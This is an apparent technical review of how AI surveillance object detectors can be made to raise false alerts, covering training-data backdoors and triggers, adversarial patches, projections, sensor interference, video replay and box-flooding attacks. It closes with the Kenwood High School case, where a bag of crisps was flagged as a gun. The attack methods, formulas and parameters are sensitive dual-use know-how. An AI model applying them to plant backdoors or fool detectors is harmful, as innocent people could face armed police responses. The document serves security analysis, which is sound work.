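An attacker who helps make the detector can plant a backdoor during training that responds to a chosen trigger, such as a small printed square or a particular T-shirt. The vendor then delivers the backdoor to every camera along with the model, so the attacker does not need to break into any of them. Checking the vendor's signature does not reveal the backdoor, because the vendor signs the model without knowing about it. The backdoor attack most relevant to false alerts is the object generation attack, in which the trigger makes the detector report an object that does not exist.

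### How a backdoor gets in

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a backdoor can get into an object detector. A company that pays others to collect and label its training pictures may receive some altered ones. Checking them is expensive because each picture can contain many objects, and a few wrong boxes look like ordinary labelling mistakes. A company that pays a contractor to train the model takes a bigger risk, since the contractor can alter the training procedure as well as the pictures. A developer may also download a pretrained model that already has a backdoor and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own pictures.

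All three are normal practice. Ma and colleagues themselves started their YOLO detectors from a model that someone else had trained.

The backdoor forms because training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on all the pictures, including the altered ones. If a certain pattern always comes with the label "person", the network can reduce its errors by treating the pattern as a sign of a person. This extra rule adds almost no errors on ordinary pictures, because the pattern does not appear in them.

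Ordinary accuracy tests also miss the backdoor, because the buyer's test pictures do not contain the trigger. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, average precision combines the share of real objects that the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right, across all confidence thresholds, and mAP is the mean over the classes. In Ma and colleagues' tests, YOLOv3 scored 86.19% without a backdoor and 86.14% with one, while YOLOv4 scored slightly higher with the backdoor than without. Adding more test pictures of the same kind would not help, because the tester would have to include the trigger, which normally only the attacker knows.

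### BadDet and its four attacks

Researchers had already used backdoors to make a detector take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, but Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, set out the wider range of things a backdoor can do to a detector. Their attacker publishes a poisoned data set and has no control over the training. The poisoning rate P is the number of altered pictures divided by the number of pictures in the whole set. The attacker blends the trigger into each picture:

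x_poisoned = α ⊗ x_trigger + (1 − α) ⊗ x

Here x is the original picture, ⊗ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and α sets how strongly the trigger shows. Chan and colleagues mostly used α = 0.5, with a small black-and-white chessboard as the trigger. At that setting, a pixel of brightness 200 drops to 100 under a black square and rises to about 228 under a white one. With α = 0.1, the same pixel changes only to 180 or about 206. This makes the trigger much harder to see, but the attacks that create or relabel objects still worked nearly as well.

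The attacker then changes the labels to match what they want the model to report. The target class is the one the attacker wants to invent, substitute or hide, and it was "person" in the main experiments.

| Attack | Position of the trigger | Change to the labels | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Anywhere in the picture | Adds a box of the target class around the trigger | 10% |
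| Regional misclassification | On each object outside the target class | Changes the object's class to the target class | 30% |
| Global misclassification | Once, in the top-left corner of the picture | Changes every object's class to the target class | 30% |
| Object disappearance | On each object of the target class | Deletes the object's box | 20% |

For object generation, the trigger was a chessboard of 9 by 9 pixels, and the box for the nonexistent person was 30 by 60 pixels, so the trigger filled less than 5% of the box. The detector had to learn to draw a person-sized box around a much smaller pattern.

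Chan and colleagues scored each model on clean pictures, to see whether it still looked normal, and on pictures with the trigger. They also scored its output on triggered pictures against the true labels, where a low score means the attack worked. Their most direct measure is the attack success rate. For object generation, this is the share of triggers that produced a box of the target class with confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5 with the intended box. For global misclassification, it is the share of objects from other classes that the model labeled as the target class because of the trigger.

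They tested YOLOv3, which finds and classifies objects in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. The pictures came from VOC and COCO, two public collections of everyday photographs with 20 and 80 classes.

| Attack success rate | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
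| Regional misclassification | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| Object disappearance | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

Object generation was the most reliable of the four attacks with both detectors, although it used the smallest trigger and the lowest poisoning rate. Chan and colleagues explain that the model only has to memorise the trigger, whereas in the other attacks the trigger has to override the features of a real object. The invented people had an average confidence above 0.95, and more than 95% of them scored above 0.98. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore remove many detections of real people before it removed the invented ones.

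Global misclassification is harder because a single trigger in the corner has to affect objects all over the picture. The 75.7% figure for YOLOv3 on VOC may be a misprint, because it is identical to the regional figure even though the text says the global attack always did worse on the same detector and data. Even at about 48%, the attack might relabel dozens of parked cars as people in a full car park with one trigger. It would have no effect in an empty yard, because it only relabels objects that are already there.

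### What fine-tuning removes

Many developers fine-tune a downloaded model on pictures they trust, so Chan and colleagues tested whether this would remove the backdoor. They trained both detectors on poisoned COCO pictures and then fine-tuned them on clean VOC pictures. Object generation still succeeded 93.8% of the time with Faster R-CNN and 92.1% with YOLOv3. The success rate of global misclassification fell from 47.4% to 13.9% with Faster R-CNN and from 48.5% to 14.5% with YOLOv3. Chan and colleagues write in their abstract that fine-tuning cannot remove the backdoor, which is right for object generation but overstated for global misclassification.

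Object generation probably survives fine-tuning because the clean pictures do not contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts what the model learned about it. The misclassification attacks also depend on how the model recognises ordinary objects, which fine-tuning changes. The effect varied a lot between classes. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the model label only 5% of televisions as people, because the two collections define "tv" differently, but it still made the model label 38% of cars as people. For a camera in a car park, the figure for cars is more relevant than the average.

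### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

Chan and colleagues' altered pictures contain boxes marked "person" with nobody in them, which anyone looking through the pictures would find. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) describes an attack that avoids this problem. It places the trigger in the middle of real objects of the target class and leaves the existing boxes unchanged, so every label is still correct.

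This works because of how detectors learn to separate objects from background. During training, a YOLO model adjusts the confidence score C of each candidate box towards

C = Pr(object) × IoU

where Pr(object) is 1 if the box is responsible for a real object and 0 if it covers only background. Since the trigger always appeared inside an object, the model learned to give a high score wherever it saw the trigger, including on an empty background.

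Cheng and colleagues chose "hair dryer" as the target class and altered every COCO training picture that contained one, about 190 of 118,000 pictures, or 0.16%. The trigger then made YOLOv3 report a hair dryer 99.1% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the newer YOLOv8, 94.2% for the transformer-based DETR, and 91.9% for Faster R-CNN. Models without the backdoor reported a hair dryer at the trigger in at most 0.4% of cases. The attack still worked 91.2% of the time on driving footage from a different collection, and its success rate stayed close to 100% after fine-tuning on 21,000 clean pictures.

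These results apply more clearly to rare objects than to people. The other two target classes, toasters and scissors, are also rare in COCO, so the attacker could put the trigger on every training example. People appear in far more pictures, and if the attacker altered only a few of those pictures, the model could recognise people without the trigger and might never learn to rely on it. A weapon would be an easier target in a general-purpose dataset where it is rare, but guns would be common in a dataset built for gun detection.

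A rare target class also makes the mAP less informative. COCO has 80 classes, so a model that failed completely on one of them would lose at most 1.25 percentage points of mAP. A buyer who looked only at the average could mistake that drop for normal variation between training runs.

### Invisible and mismatched triggers

With the attacks above, a person who examined the picture behind a false alert might notice a chessboard or a square of noise. *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) used changes too small to see. The attacker trains a second neural network together with the detector to compute these changes for each picture. No pixel could change by more than 0.01 for the YOLO models or 0.02 for Faster R-CNN. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, those limits are about 2.5 and 5 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

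The success rates for object generation were only a little lower than with visible triggers.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Invented object | Faster R-CNN | YOLO models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Some pictures and their labels | Small chessboard | Person | 95.4–98.1% | 95.8–98.3% (v3) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Some pictures | Square of noise | Hair dryer | 91.9% | 99.1% (v3), 96.3% (v8) |
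| Shin | The whole training process | Invisible change | Person | 87.1% | 95.2% (v3), 93.4% (v5) |

The studies measure success slightly differently. Chan et al. and Shin required an IoU above 0.5 with the intended box, while Cheng et al. looked for a box of the right class around the trigger.

An invisible trigger is less useful against a camera than one would expect from these figures. The disturbance is computed for one picture, so the attacker has to change the frame after the camera captures it and before the detector analyses it. Someone with that much access could probably forge an alert directly. The attacker also could not simply print the trigger, because sensor noise and changes in the light would probably mask such small differences.

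In *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the advantages of both types. They poisoned the training pictures with an invisible trigger, then computed a visible one that activated the same backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the invisible trigger cut YOLOv5's mAP from 54.7% to 8.5%, and the visible one cut it to 16.4%. At 3%, each trigger cut it by more than half. At 1%, the triggers lowered mAP hardly more than they did in a model without a backdoor.

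These triggers made the detector miss objects but did not make it report false ones. Li and colleagues also added them digitally across the whole picture, so an attacker could not yet print the visible trigger and hold it up to a camera. If the method could also make the detector report false objects, it would make an investigation harder, because someone who found a suspicious sticker near a camera could not trace it by searching the training pictures for the same pattern.

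### Physical triggers

A printed trigger appears smaller as it moves away from the camera, and its appearance also changes with the angle and the light. A shape 20 pixels wide at 5 metres is only 10 pixels wide at 10 metres, and the Austrian prototype would shrink it to about 4 before running the detector. Chan and colleagues inserted their triggers into image files, so their results don't reflect these changes.

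*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) studied backdoors that hide people from a detector. When the researchers trained YOLOv5 with BadDet's method, the trigger hid only 20% of people, even in digital images. They attributed the low rate to the trigger's fixed size, and when they scaled it to the size of each person, the success rate rose to 86%. Chan and colleagues had reported rates between 55% and 80% for disappearance, but they used other detectors and counted the poisoning rate differently, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

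They then improved the backdoor by training the model on triggers distorted to imitate difficult conditions, and compared it with an ordinary backdoor in computer-generated scenes. With the trigger 2 metres away, the ordinary backdoor worked 92% of the time and the improved one every time. At 12 metres, the rates were 13% and 79%. With the person turned 60 degrees away from the camera, they fell to 4% and 29%. The percentages are consistent with only 24 pictures for each condition, so small differences mean little. In nine real videos of a person wearing the trigger on a T-shirt, the ordinary backdoor hid the person in 3% to 22% of frames and the improved one in 36% to 78%, with no clear loss in the rain.

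Ma and colleagues (2025) also tested hiding and report much higher rates. They bought blue T-shirts with a cartoon bear for about $3.50 each and added 552 pictures of people wearing them to the training set, with no box around anyone in blue. They then filmed 19 videos totalling about 11,800 frames. Outdoors, at up to 7 metres, the shirt hid its wearer from each of three single-pass detectors in an average of at least 98% of frames. It also worked at up to 10 metres on a busy basketball court. Indoors, where the light was poorer, the average for YOLOv3 fell to 90.5%. When people walked away from the camera and the bear was out of sight, the detectors found them normally.

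Several of these findings should also apply to false alerts. The detector must recognise the trigger whether the backdoor makes it miss a person or report one who isn't there, and Ma and colleagues showed that it can recognise an ordinary shirt in realistic conditions. The methods of planting a backdoor do not depend on what it does, and neither do the unchanged accuracy scores. Small models are probably not safer. In Qian and colleagues' digital tests, a detector using MobileNetV3, a compact network designed for phones, was almost as vulnerable as one using the larger ResNet-50, at 84% and 87% respectively.

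Other findings about hiding attacks may not apply to false alerts. Faster R-CNN resisted Ma and colleagues' hiding attack when they only poisoned the data, at a rate of 3%, and they had to alter the training procedure to reach an average success rate of up to 94%. In the digital tests of object generation, poisoned data alone was enough to fool Faster R-CNN. Chan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both found object generation more reliable than disappearance, but Shin found the opposite, so it is unclear which would work better with a printed trigger. The physical results make an induced false alert plausible, but the video tests did not include one.

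A false alert also does not need to last as long as a disguise, because an invented person may need to appear in only a few frames to raise an alert, while a hidden person who reappears in a few frames may be caught. Suppose that a printed trigger created a false person in 36% of frames, the lowest rate in Qian and colleagues' videos, and that each frame was independent of the others. A system that reacts to a single frame, like the Austrian one, would have a 99% chance of raising a false alert within ten frames. But only 0.6% of ten-frame windows would satisfy a rule that requires eight detections. At 78%, the highest rate in the videos, 62% of windows would satisfy it. Successive frames are not independent, so a persistence rule would give less protection than these figures suggest.

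Everyday triggers could also cause false alerts without the attacker nearby. Chan and colleagues found that pictures of a watermelon or a Poké Ball worked about as well as the chessboard as triggers. If the trigger were a common T-shirt or a delivery company's logo, innocent passers-by would set off alerts on every camera running the compromised model. But a common trigger is also more likely to turn up in a buyer's tests, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to choose something unusual.

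### Backdoors that wait for compression

A buyer who inspects the original model carefully may still miss a backdoor that becomes active only after quantization. The attacker can exploit rounding, which can turn a tiny difference between two weights into a much larger one. In the earlier example of 8-bit storage, the step size was about 0.0079. A weight of 0.3031 rounds down to 38 steps, which the chip reads back as 0.2992, while a weight of 0.3032 rounds up to 39 steps, or 0.3071.

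Rounding one weight has little effect, but a detector has millions of weights. An attacker who controls the training and knows how the buyer will round the weights can place many of them just above or just below a rounding boundary, so that rounding moves them together in directions that activate the backdoor. The original model does not respond to the trigger, so even someone who suspected the right trigger and tried it on that model would see nothing wrong.

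The method depends on guessing correctly what the buyer will do. A different step size changes the rounding boundaries, and fine-tuning before quantization moves the weights. But many developers use the standard tools for a particular chip, so their choices may not be difficult to guess. An attacker could in principle exploit compilation in a similar way, because a compiler may combine or reorder operations, which slightly alters the results. It is therefore safest to inspect the finished file running on the camera's chip. An ordinary accuracy test on that file would still miss the backdoor unless the test pictures contained the trigger.

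### Face recognition and image processing

In face recognition, a backdoor can produce a false match with a real person. These systems usually turn each face into a list of numbers and report a match when the list is close enough to a stored one. A backdoor can make these numbers move towards those of a chosen person when somebody wears the trigger. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which sunglasses were the trigger for deceiving a face recognition system. If the chosen person were on a watch list, the system would report a wanted person who was not there. The guard would see a real face and have to notice that it belonged to somebody else.

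A backdoor can also be in the image signal processor, which produces the picture that the detector analyses. Some newer surveillance cameras use neural networks for this step. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Invisibility Cloak*, trained such networks to remove anyone wearing a cloak with a certain repeated pattern and fill the gap with a plausible background. The processed pictures fooled a modern detector every time and fooled 73% of the volunteers who viewed them.

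That attack hides people, but a simpler version that Zhu and colleagues tried first could also add objects. They trained a noise-removal network on pairs of trigger and target images so that it replaced the trigger with the target, and it made a nonexistent stop sign appear. A stop sign is flat and always looks much the same. A convincing intruder would be harder to create because it would have to move and match the scene's light and perspective.

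If an attacker managed it, the false alert would be unusually hard to recognise. The detector would be working correctly, so inspecting its model would reveal nothing, and a second detector given the same picture would probably raise the same alert. A guard who opened the picture would also see an intruder. The sensor's original readings would show that nobody was there, but Zhu and colleagues assume that cameras discard them once the picture is ready.

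## Scenes and signals that fool an untampered model

An attacker without access to the device or the training data can still cause a false alert by changing the model's input. The attacker can alter the scene in front of the camera, interfere with the sensor, or modify the video on its way to the detector. Most of the research is about cars, because a false pedestrian or stop sign can make a car brake, and only some of it applies to surveillance cameras.

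### Pictures and projections

The simplest way to fool an untampered model is to show the camera a picture of a person. Detectors learn from photographs in which nearly everything with the shape and colours of a person is a person, so their training gives them little basis for rejecting a poster or a projection. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested projected and displayed images on two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X's and the Mobileye 630, without access to either model. The Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour for a pedestrian projected onto the road, and it stopped for a stop sign that appeared for half a second in an advertisement on a television. When they projected signs onto a screen two metres in front of the car, it recognised every one that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds.

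A persistence rule would add little protection. At the Austrian prototype's 15.2 frames a second, eight frames take about half a second, so the attacker would only need to leave the projector on slightly longer. Projections also show up best in the dark, when rules against trespassing usually apply. Someone who opened the picture would probably notice a flat, glowing figure, but anyone sent to the site after the projector was off would find nothing.

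The attacker does not always have to be at the scene. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes breaking into a network to hide a false road sign in an advertisement before it goes to the printer, so that driver-assistance systems react to the finished poster. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic pictures, which look like solid objects from one position and like stretched drawings from elsewhere. In driving-simulator tests that required no access to the model, the pictures succeeded every time at 7 to 8 metres in sun or cloud, and 50% to 100% of the time at 4 to 7 metres in the evening and at night. They might work better against fixed cameras than against the cars they were designed for, because a fixed camera stays in one position, while a car passes through the right one only briefly.

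*Ghost Attack* (2026) adapts a nineteenth-century optical illusion, which makes an image appear in free space, to attack face recognition. The attacker needs no access to the model, the camera hardware or the person whose face appears. An earlier method projected light onto a real face and required access to both the person and the model, as well as a pattern computed for each target. Like a backdoor in face recognition, the attack could cause a false match with somebody on a watch list.

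### Patterns computed for one detector

An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern computed to make an untampered model err. It does not have to look like the object that the detector reports. The attacker pastes the pattern into many pictures, runs the detector on them, and repeatedly adjusts the colours so that the score of the chosen class rises. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *TPatch*, give a formula for this, the core of which is

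minimise over p: E[−log(q × c)]

Here p is the pattern, q is the detector's score for the presence of any object at that spot, and c is its score for the chosen class. E is the average over many scenes, positions, sizes, angles and colours. The logarithm heavily penalises conditions in which the pattern fails. A pattern with a combined score of 0.9 by day and 0.01 at dusk has an average penalty of 2.36, while one that scores 0.5 at both times has a penalty of 0.69, so the second is better by this measure. Without the averaging, a pattern might work only in the exact picture the attacker used to compute it. The full formula also has terms for the position of the box, for smooth colours that a printer can reproduce, and for making the pattern resemble a cartoon or painting.

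The TPatch pattern is unusual because it does nothing until a sound blurs the camera's picture. For the road tests, the researchers printed patches on boards 60 centimetres square and tried to make three detectors report a stop sign. They mounted a phone on the front of a small self-driving vehicle, drove it towards the board from about 15 metres away at 5 kilometres per hour, and ran the detectors on the recordings. When the patch had been computed for the detector being tested, the false sign appeared in an average of 86.4% of frames. That average is inflated because it counts only the best 150 consecutive frames out of about 300.

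The attacker may not need the exact model. Patches computed for one detector and shown to another caused false detections of the sign in an average of 64.2% of frames, with results ranging from 20.0% to 92.7%. The lowest result came from a patch computed for Faster R-CNN and shown to YOLOv5. All three detectors are several years old, and an attacker would probably need to compute a new patch for a camera with a current model.

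Distance is a greater obstacle for surveillance cameras. In digital tests on YOLOv5, very small patches hardly ever worked, and the success rate jumped when the patch reached 32 pixels across and again at 64. If a camera has a 90-degree view and shrinks its picture to 640 pixels across, the 60-centimetre board would be 32 pixels wide at 6 metres but only 13 at 15 metres. To reach 32 pixels at 15 metres, the attacker would need a board 1.5 metres wide. A board that size might pass for an advertisement in a car park, but it would be difficult to carry in unnoticed.

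The road tests also produced false detections only of stop signs, not of people. The HiddenLayer team ran the clearest physical test on a security camera, but it was trying to hide people from Wyze cameras rather than cause false detections of them, and its printed images worked unreliably.

### Sound, light and radio interference

The sound in TPatch acts on the camera's image stabilisation. Small motion sensors measure the camera's shaking so that it can compensate. Ultrasound at the right pitch makes them report false movement, and the camera blurs the picture by correcting for it. With the loudspeakers at the roadside, the false stop sign appeared in 98% of the best 50 frames at 5 metres, 74% at 6 metres and 48% at 7 metres. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the sound weakening with distance, so these results give little indication of how far away the board itself can be.

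*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes a related attack called Poltergeist that uses the blur alone to make a model misread a picture. In the TPatch tests, blur without a patch hid a real stop sign in only 3.3% of frames, which suggests that the patch's pattern caused most of the effect there. Neither attack would affect a camera without motion-based stabilisation, which many fixed cameras lack.

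Light can disturb the sensor more directly. Many sensors read a picture row by row, so a laser that flickers quickly enough brightens some rows and not others, which leaves coloured stripes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that used such stripes to mislead image classifiers, and other work that used lens flare to change how a classifier labelled traffic signs. Both results concern classifiers, so neither shows that stripes or flare could make a detector report a person who isn't there. A strong laser can also blind or destroy a camera.

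Strong electromagnetic interference can also corrupt the signal between the sensor and the processor. This typically produces stripes or false colours, and controlling it well enough to create an image recognisable as a person would be much harder. Sensor interference alone is therefore more likely to make a camera miss something or stop working than to trigger a false alert of the attacker's choosing.

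### Inserted and replayed video

When the camera and the detector are separate machines, an attacker on the network between them may be able to replace the video, most easily with old footage from the same camera. If the detector recognised a person in the original footage, it should recognise the same person in the replay with much the same confidence, so the attacker doesn't need to compute a pattern to fool it. Neither a higher threshold nor a persistence rule would help. The picture attached to the alert would show a real person with the right perspective and shadows, but the attacker would have to match the weather and any clock in the picture.

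To replay footage, an attacker must intercept the stream or impersonate the camera, which is difficult if both ends encrypt the connection and check each other's identity. Signed video, in which the camera attaches a cryptographic signature to its footage, would let the analyser reject substituted footage. A replay's success depends mainly on access to the connection, so it has no meaningful success rate or working distance to compare with a patch's.

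*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) distinguishes between tampering with camera data inside the software and projecting false lane markings onto the road. In that study, tampering with the data produced visible corruption, while the projected markings looked authentic both to people and on camera. Replaying clean footage would avoid the visible corruption.

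An attacker who controls the stream can also alter the pixels slightly instead of replacing the whole picture. *Adversarial Attacks on Artificial Intelligence of Things-based Operational Technologies in Theme Parks* reports one of the few such experiments on surveillance footage, which used a public collection of crime videos. The changes reduced the accuracy of the image classifier EfficientNet from 87.45% to 61.23% and that of the smaller MobileNet from 81.40% to 55.17%. These figures do not measure false alerts separately, because accuracy also falls when a model misses a crime. The experiment altered files rather than a live camera stream.

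Analyzing video inside the camera largely prevents an attacker from substituting false footage, because the frames go from the sensor to the detector within one housing. An attacker would have to open the camera or take control of its software, and could then forge the alert directly. Substitution is still possible when an edge box receives video from several cameras over a local network. Hybrid systems are partly exposed too, because the camera detects a person and then sends a clip elsewhere for confirmation. Somebody who replaced that clip could not cause the first detection but might make a mistaken one look genuine.

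### Flooding a detector with boxes

Attackers can also create false detections by exploiting non-maximum suppression, the step that removes overlapping boxes. It compares boxes in pairs, and if no two overlap enough for it to remove one, n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Going from 80 boxes to 19,200 therefore raises the number of comparisons from 3,160 to about 184 million. An attacker who can make the detector propose thousands of small, separate boxes may slow it down, fill its output with false objects, or both.

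*Daedalus* (2019) describes an attack that makes a detector report false objects. It alters images so that the detector's proposed boxes shrink until they no longer overlap, and the step that removes duplicates then keeps them. The false positive rate rose to 99.9%, and mean average precision (mAP) fell to zero. The attacker can compute the alterations on several popular detectors instead of the victim's own. The paper also reports success with printed posters.

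*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that slows a detector by adding one computed pattern to every frame of a video. The attacker needs both the detector's weights and control of the stream. The detector tested was a small YOLOv5 with a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an overlap limit of 0.45, the same settings as in the Austrian prototype. On driving pictures, the pattern led the detector to produce about 9,000 boxes instead of 80 for the overlap-removal step, while it still found 77% of the real objects. A stronger version produced 19,200 boxes, but the detector then found only 18% of the objects. On video, the stronger version cut the speed from about 40 frames a second to 16.

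The attack causes delay and also leaves boxes around nonexistent objects in the final output. Shapira and colleagues list removing these boxes as future work because they make the attack easier to notice. They could give the boxes any class, including "person". However, the boxes are tiny, and the method stops rewarding a higher score once a box passes the threshold of 0.25. A camera might discard most of them if it requires a minimum object size or a score of 0.5, as the Wyze models do.

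The Austrian prototype reacts only when the number of people it detects rises from zero, so a flood of false detections would probably cause just one alert. But while the flood continued, a real person who walked in would not cause an alert.

Detector software usually limits how many boxes it reports. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the default limit in Ultralytics, a popular YOLO package, as 300. It also describes a test in which reducing the limit to 10 left 6 to 8 boxes under attack, compared with 5 in normal pictures. The software applies the limit after removing overlapping boxes, so the limit does not reduce the work of that step. It is even less useful against false alerts, because a single false detection of a person is enough to trigger an alert.

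Some current detectors, such as the edge model analysed in *YOLO26* (2026), skip overlap removal. This eliminates the delay at that step but not the false boxes. *TrackFlood* (2026) shows that a flood of these boxes then slows the tracker, the software that follows each object from frame to frame. Gu and colleagues report that on a Jetson AGX Orin edge computer, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels made the whole process 1.09 to 1.47 times slower with one common tracker, and no frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32 levels and another tracker, processing took up to 13.54 times as long, and every frame missed the deadline. Both tests altered the frames digitally, and a guard might well notice changes of 32 levels.

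Of the flooding attacks, DetStorm has the strongest evidence of working physically. In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues use a camera to map the surroundings and a projector to cast suitable patterns on the road, cars and buildings. They mostly assume that the attacker knows the detector's weights. The number of detected objects rose by 506% in simulated experiments, and delays reached 8.1 seconds in real driving tests. The false objects also persisted through every tracker they tried.

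### Are physical attacks too fragile to matter?

Researchers disagree about how far these results hold outside the laboratory. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four flooding attacks, including Daedalus and Phantom Sponges, on 15 YOLO models and called them "just fantasy" in their current form. An attack computed for one model version or size did not work on another, and patterns meant to work on any image failed even when the researchers switched between two driving-image datasets. The delays stayed within what the systems could tolerate.

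Gu and colleagues accept much of this but point out some limits. Monteuuis and colleagues measured how long overlap removal took for artificial numbers of boxes, then judged whether an attack could produce enough boxes, rather than timing every attack on every device. On a graphics card, an attack could not. On an ordinary processor, which some cheap edge devices presumably use for this step, the delay could reach 2 seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed below half a second with YOLOv8.

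Other tests found larger effects on small computers. *Overload* (2023) studied flooding on edge devices and, according to Gu and colleagues, made a single picture take up to ten times as long to process. Wang (2025) reports in *Can't Slow Me Down* that a specially trained detector ran at 43 frames a second under attack on a Jetson Orin NX, up from 13. Such delays matter far more in a car than for a guard waiting for an alert.

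The sceptical study is less reassuring about the number of false boxes, which matters more for false alerts than the delay does. With the default limit of 300, the attacks still left 152 to 300 boxes in the detector's output, so they could still produce false detections on the model they were computed for, although each of three defences eliminated this effect.

The evidence on physical attacks is also mixed. Monteuuis helped to develop DetStorm, yet he and his colleagues argue that it shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges. They did not test it because they found no public code, although the DetStorm paper gives an address for the code. Muller and colleagues dismiss the Daedalus posters, which had to be within 1.8 metres of the camera and caused a delay of at most 0.03 seconds. They argue that an attacker who could get that close could simply cover the lens. This is a good objection if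 the attacker wants to disable the camera, but covering the lens would not make it report a person.

Studies disagree in the same way about ordinary patches. *PHANTOM* claims that patches become significantly less effective when light and weather change, whereas Zhu and colleagues found almost no loss in daylight, at dusk or against the light. Their calculation included colour and brightness changes, which may explain the difference, but they did not test rain or fog.

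| Attack | Access to the model | Test conditions | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected objects (Nassi and colleagues) | None | Commercial driver-assistance systems; screen 2 m away in the timing test | Braking for false pedestrians and signs |
| Perspective pictures (*PHANTOM*) | None | Driving simulator, 4–8 m | 50–100% success |
| Patch and sound (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights of the same or a similar detector | Phone on a slow vehicle; sound source up to 7 m away | False stop sign in 64–86% of frames on average |
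| Posters (*Daedalus*) | Weights of the same or similar detectors | Within 1.8 m of the camera | Many false boxes, little delay |
| Digital flood (Shapira and colleagues) | Weights, plus control of the video | Recorded driving video | Thousands of extra boxes; 16 frames a second |
| Projected flood (Muller and colleagues) | Usually the weights | Simulation and real driving | Six times as many objects; delays up to 8.1 seconds |

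Surveillance cameras differ from cars in some ways that help the attacker. A fixed camera has nearly the same view all day, so an attacker could spend the 22 to 39 minutes that a Daedalus pattern takes to compute, or return later with a better one. Anyone can also buy the same camera, which makes it easier to meet the attack's requirement of knowing the exact model. But the camera is often high up and far from anything the attacker can reach, and an update to the detector could make a computed pattern useless.

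Tracking may also filter out some attacks. Gu and colleagues cite work suggesting that an attack may have to fool the detector more than 98% of the time to change what a tracker reports. A simple persistence rule is easier to fool. If a patch worked in 86.4% of frames, as in the best windows of the TPatch tests, and the frames were independent, about 86% of ten-frame windows would contain the eight detections the rule requires.

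A sceptic could also argue that a computed patch is rarely worth the trouble. A toy gun or a life-size photograph of a person may cause the same alert with much less effort and no knowledge of the model, and would probably still work after the model was updated. The patch's main advantage is that it can look harmless, so a guard who opened the picture might see only a poster and blame the detector.

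## What happens after a false alert

A false alert does most of its harm through the people who act on it. Somebody looks at the picture, the system notifies other people, one of them calls the police, and officers arrive expecting a criminal. Anyone along the way can stop the error or pass it on in a form that sounds more certain. The fullest evidence comes from an accidental false alert at a Maryland high school in October 2025. The system there took video from ordinary cameras, and people reviewed what the software flagged, so the case helps explain how people respond to a false alert but doesn't show that anyone can compromise an edge device.

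### From the detector to the police

Baltimore County's school district introduced Omnilert's gun detector in 2023. The software searches images from the schools' existing cameras. There are 9,500 of these cameras according to a state inspector general's report described by The Baltimore Banner, or "over 7,000" according to the district. If an object looks enough like a gun to pass a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff check the image and decide whether to forward it. The district allocates $560,000 a year for this service, according to the Newsweek article *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026).

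Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the next step. Staff in the district's safety department validate or cancel each forwarded alert. They notify the county police if they validate it, and nobody is supposed to do anything more if they cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, for information only. The procedure therefore requires two groups of reviewers to agree that a picture may show a gun before any officers set out.

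### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends for a ride home after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged the bag of Doritos in his hand as a possible gun, and the company's staff forwarded the image within seconds.

| Time | Event | Who gives the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert | School district |
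| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police representative review the alert and cancel it | School district |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours | School district |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers | Lawsuit |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives | School district |

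The first officer therefore arrived about 17 minutes after the district decided there was no threat. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline and the students' lawsuit put it before the police were called.

Omnilert had sent a picture of something that might be a gun, but The Independent's *Cops handcuff student after AI tool mistook his bag of Doritos* reports that police told a local television station officers had responded to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description doesn't mention that software had made the identification or that anyone had rejected it.

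Allen said that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the lawsuit, which describes at least six cars and eight officers and says that the officers handcuffed and searched all four boys. The officers found no weapon.

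### The inspector general's findings

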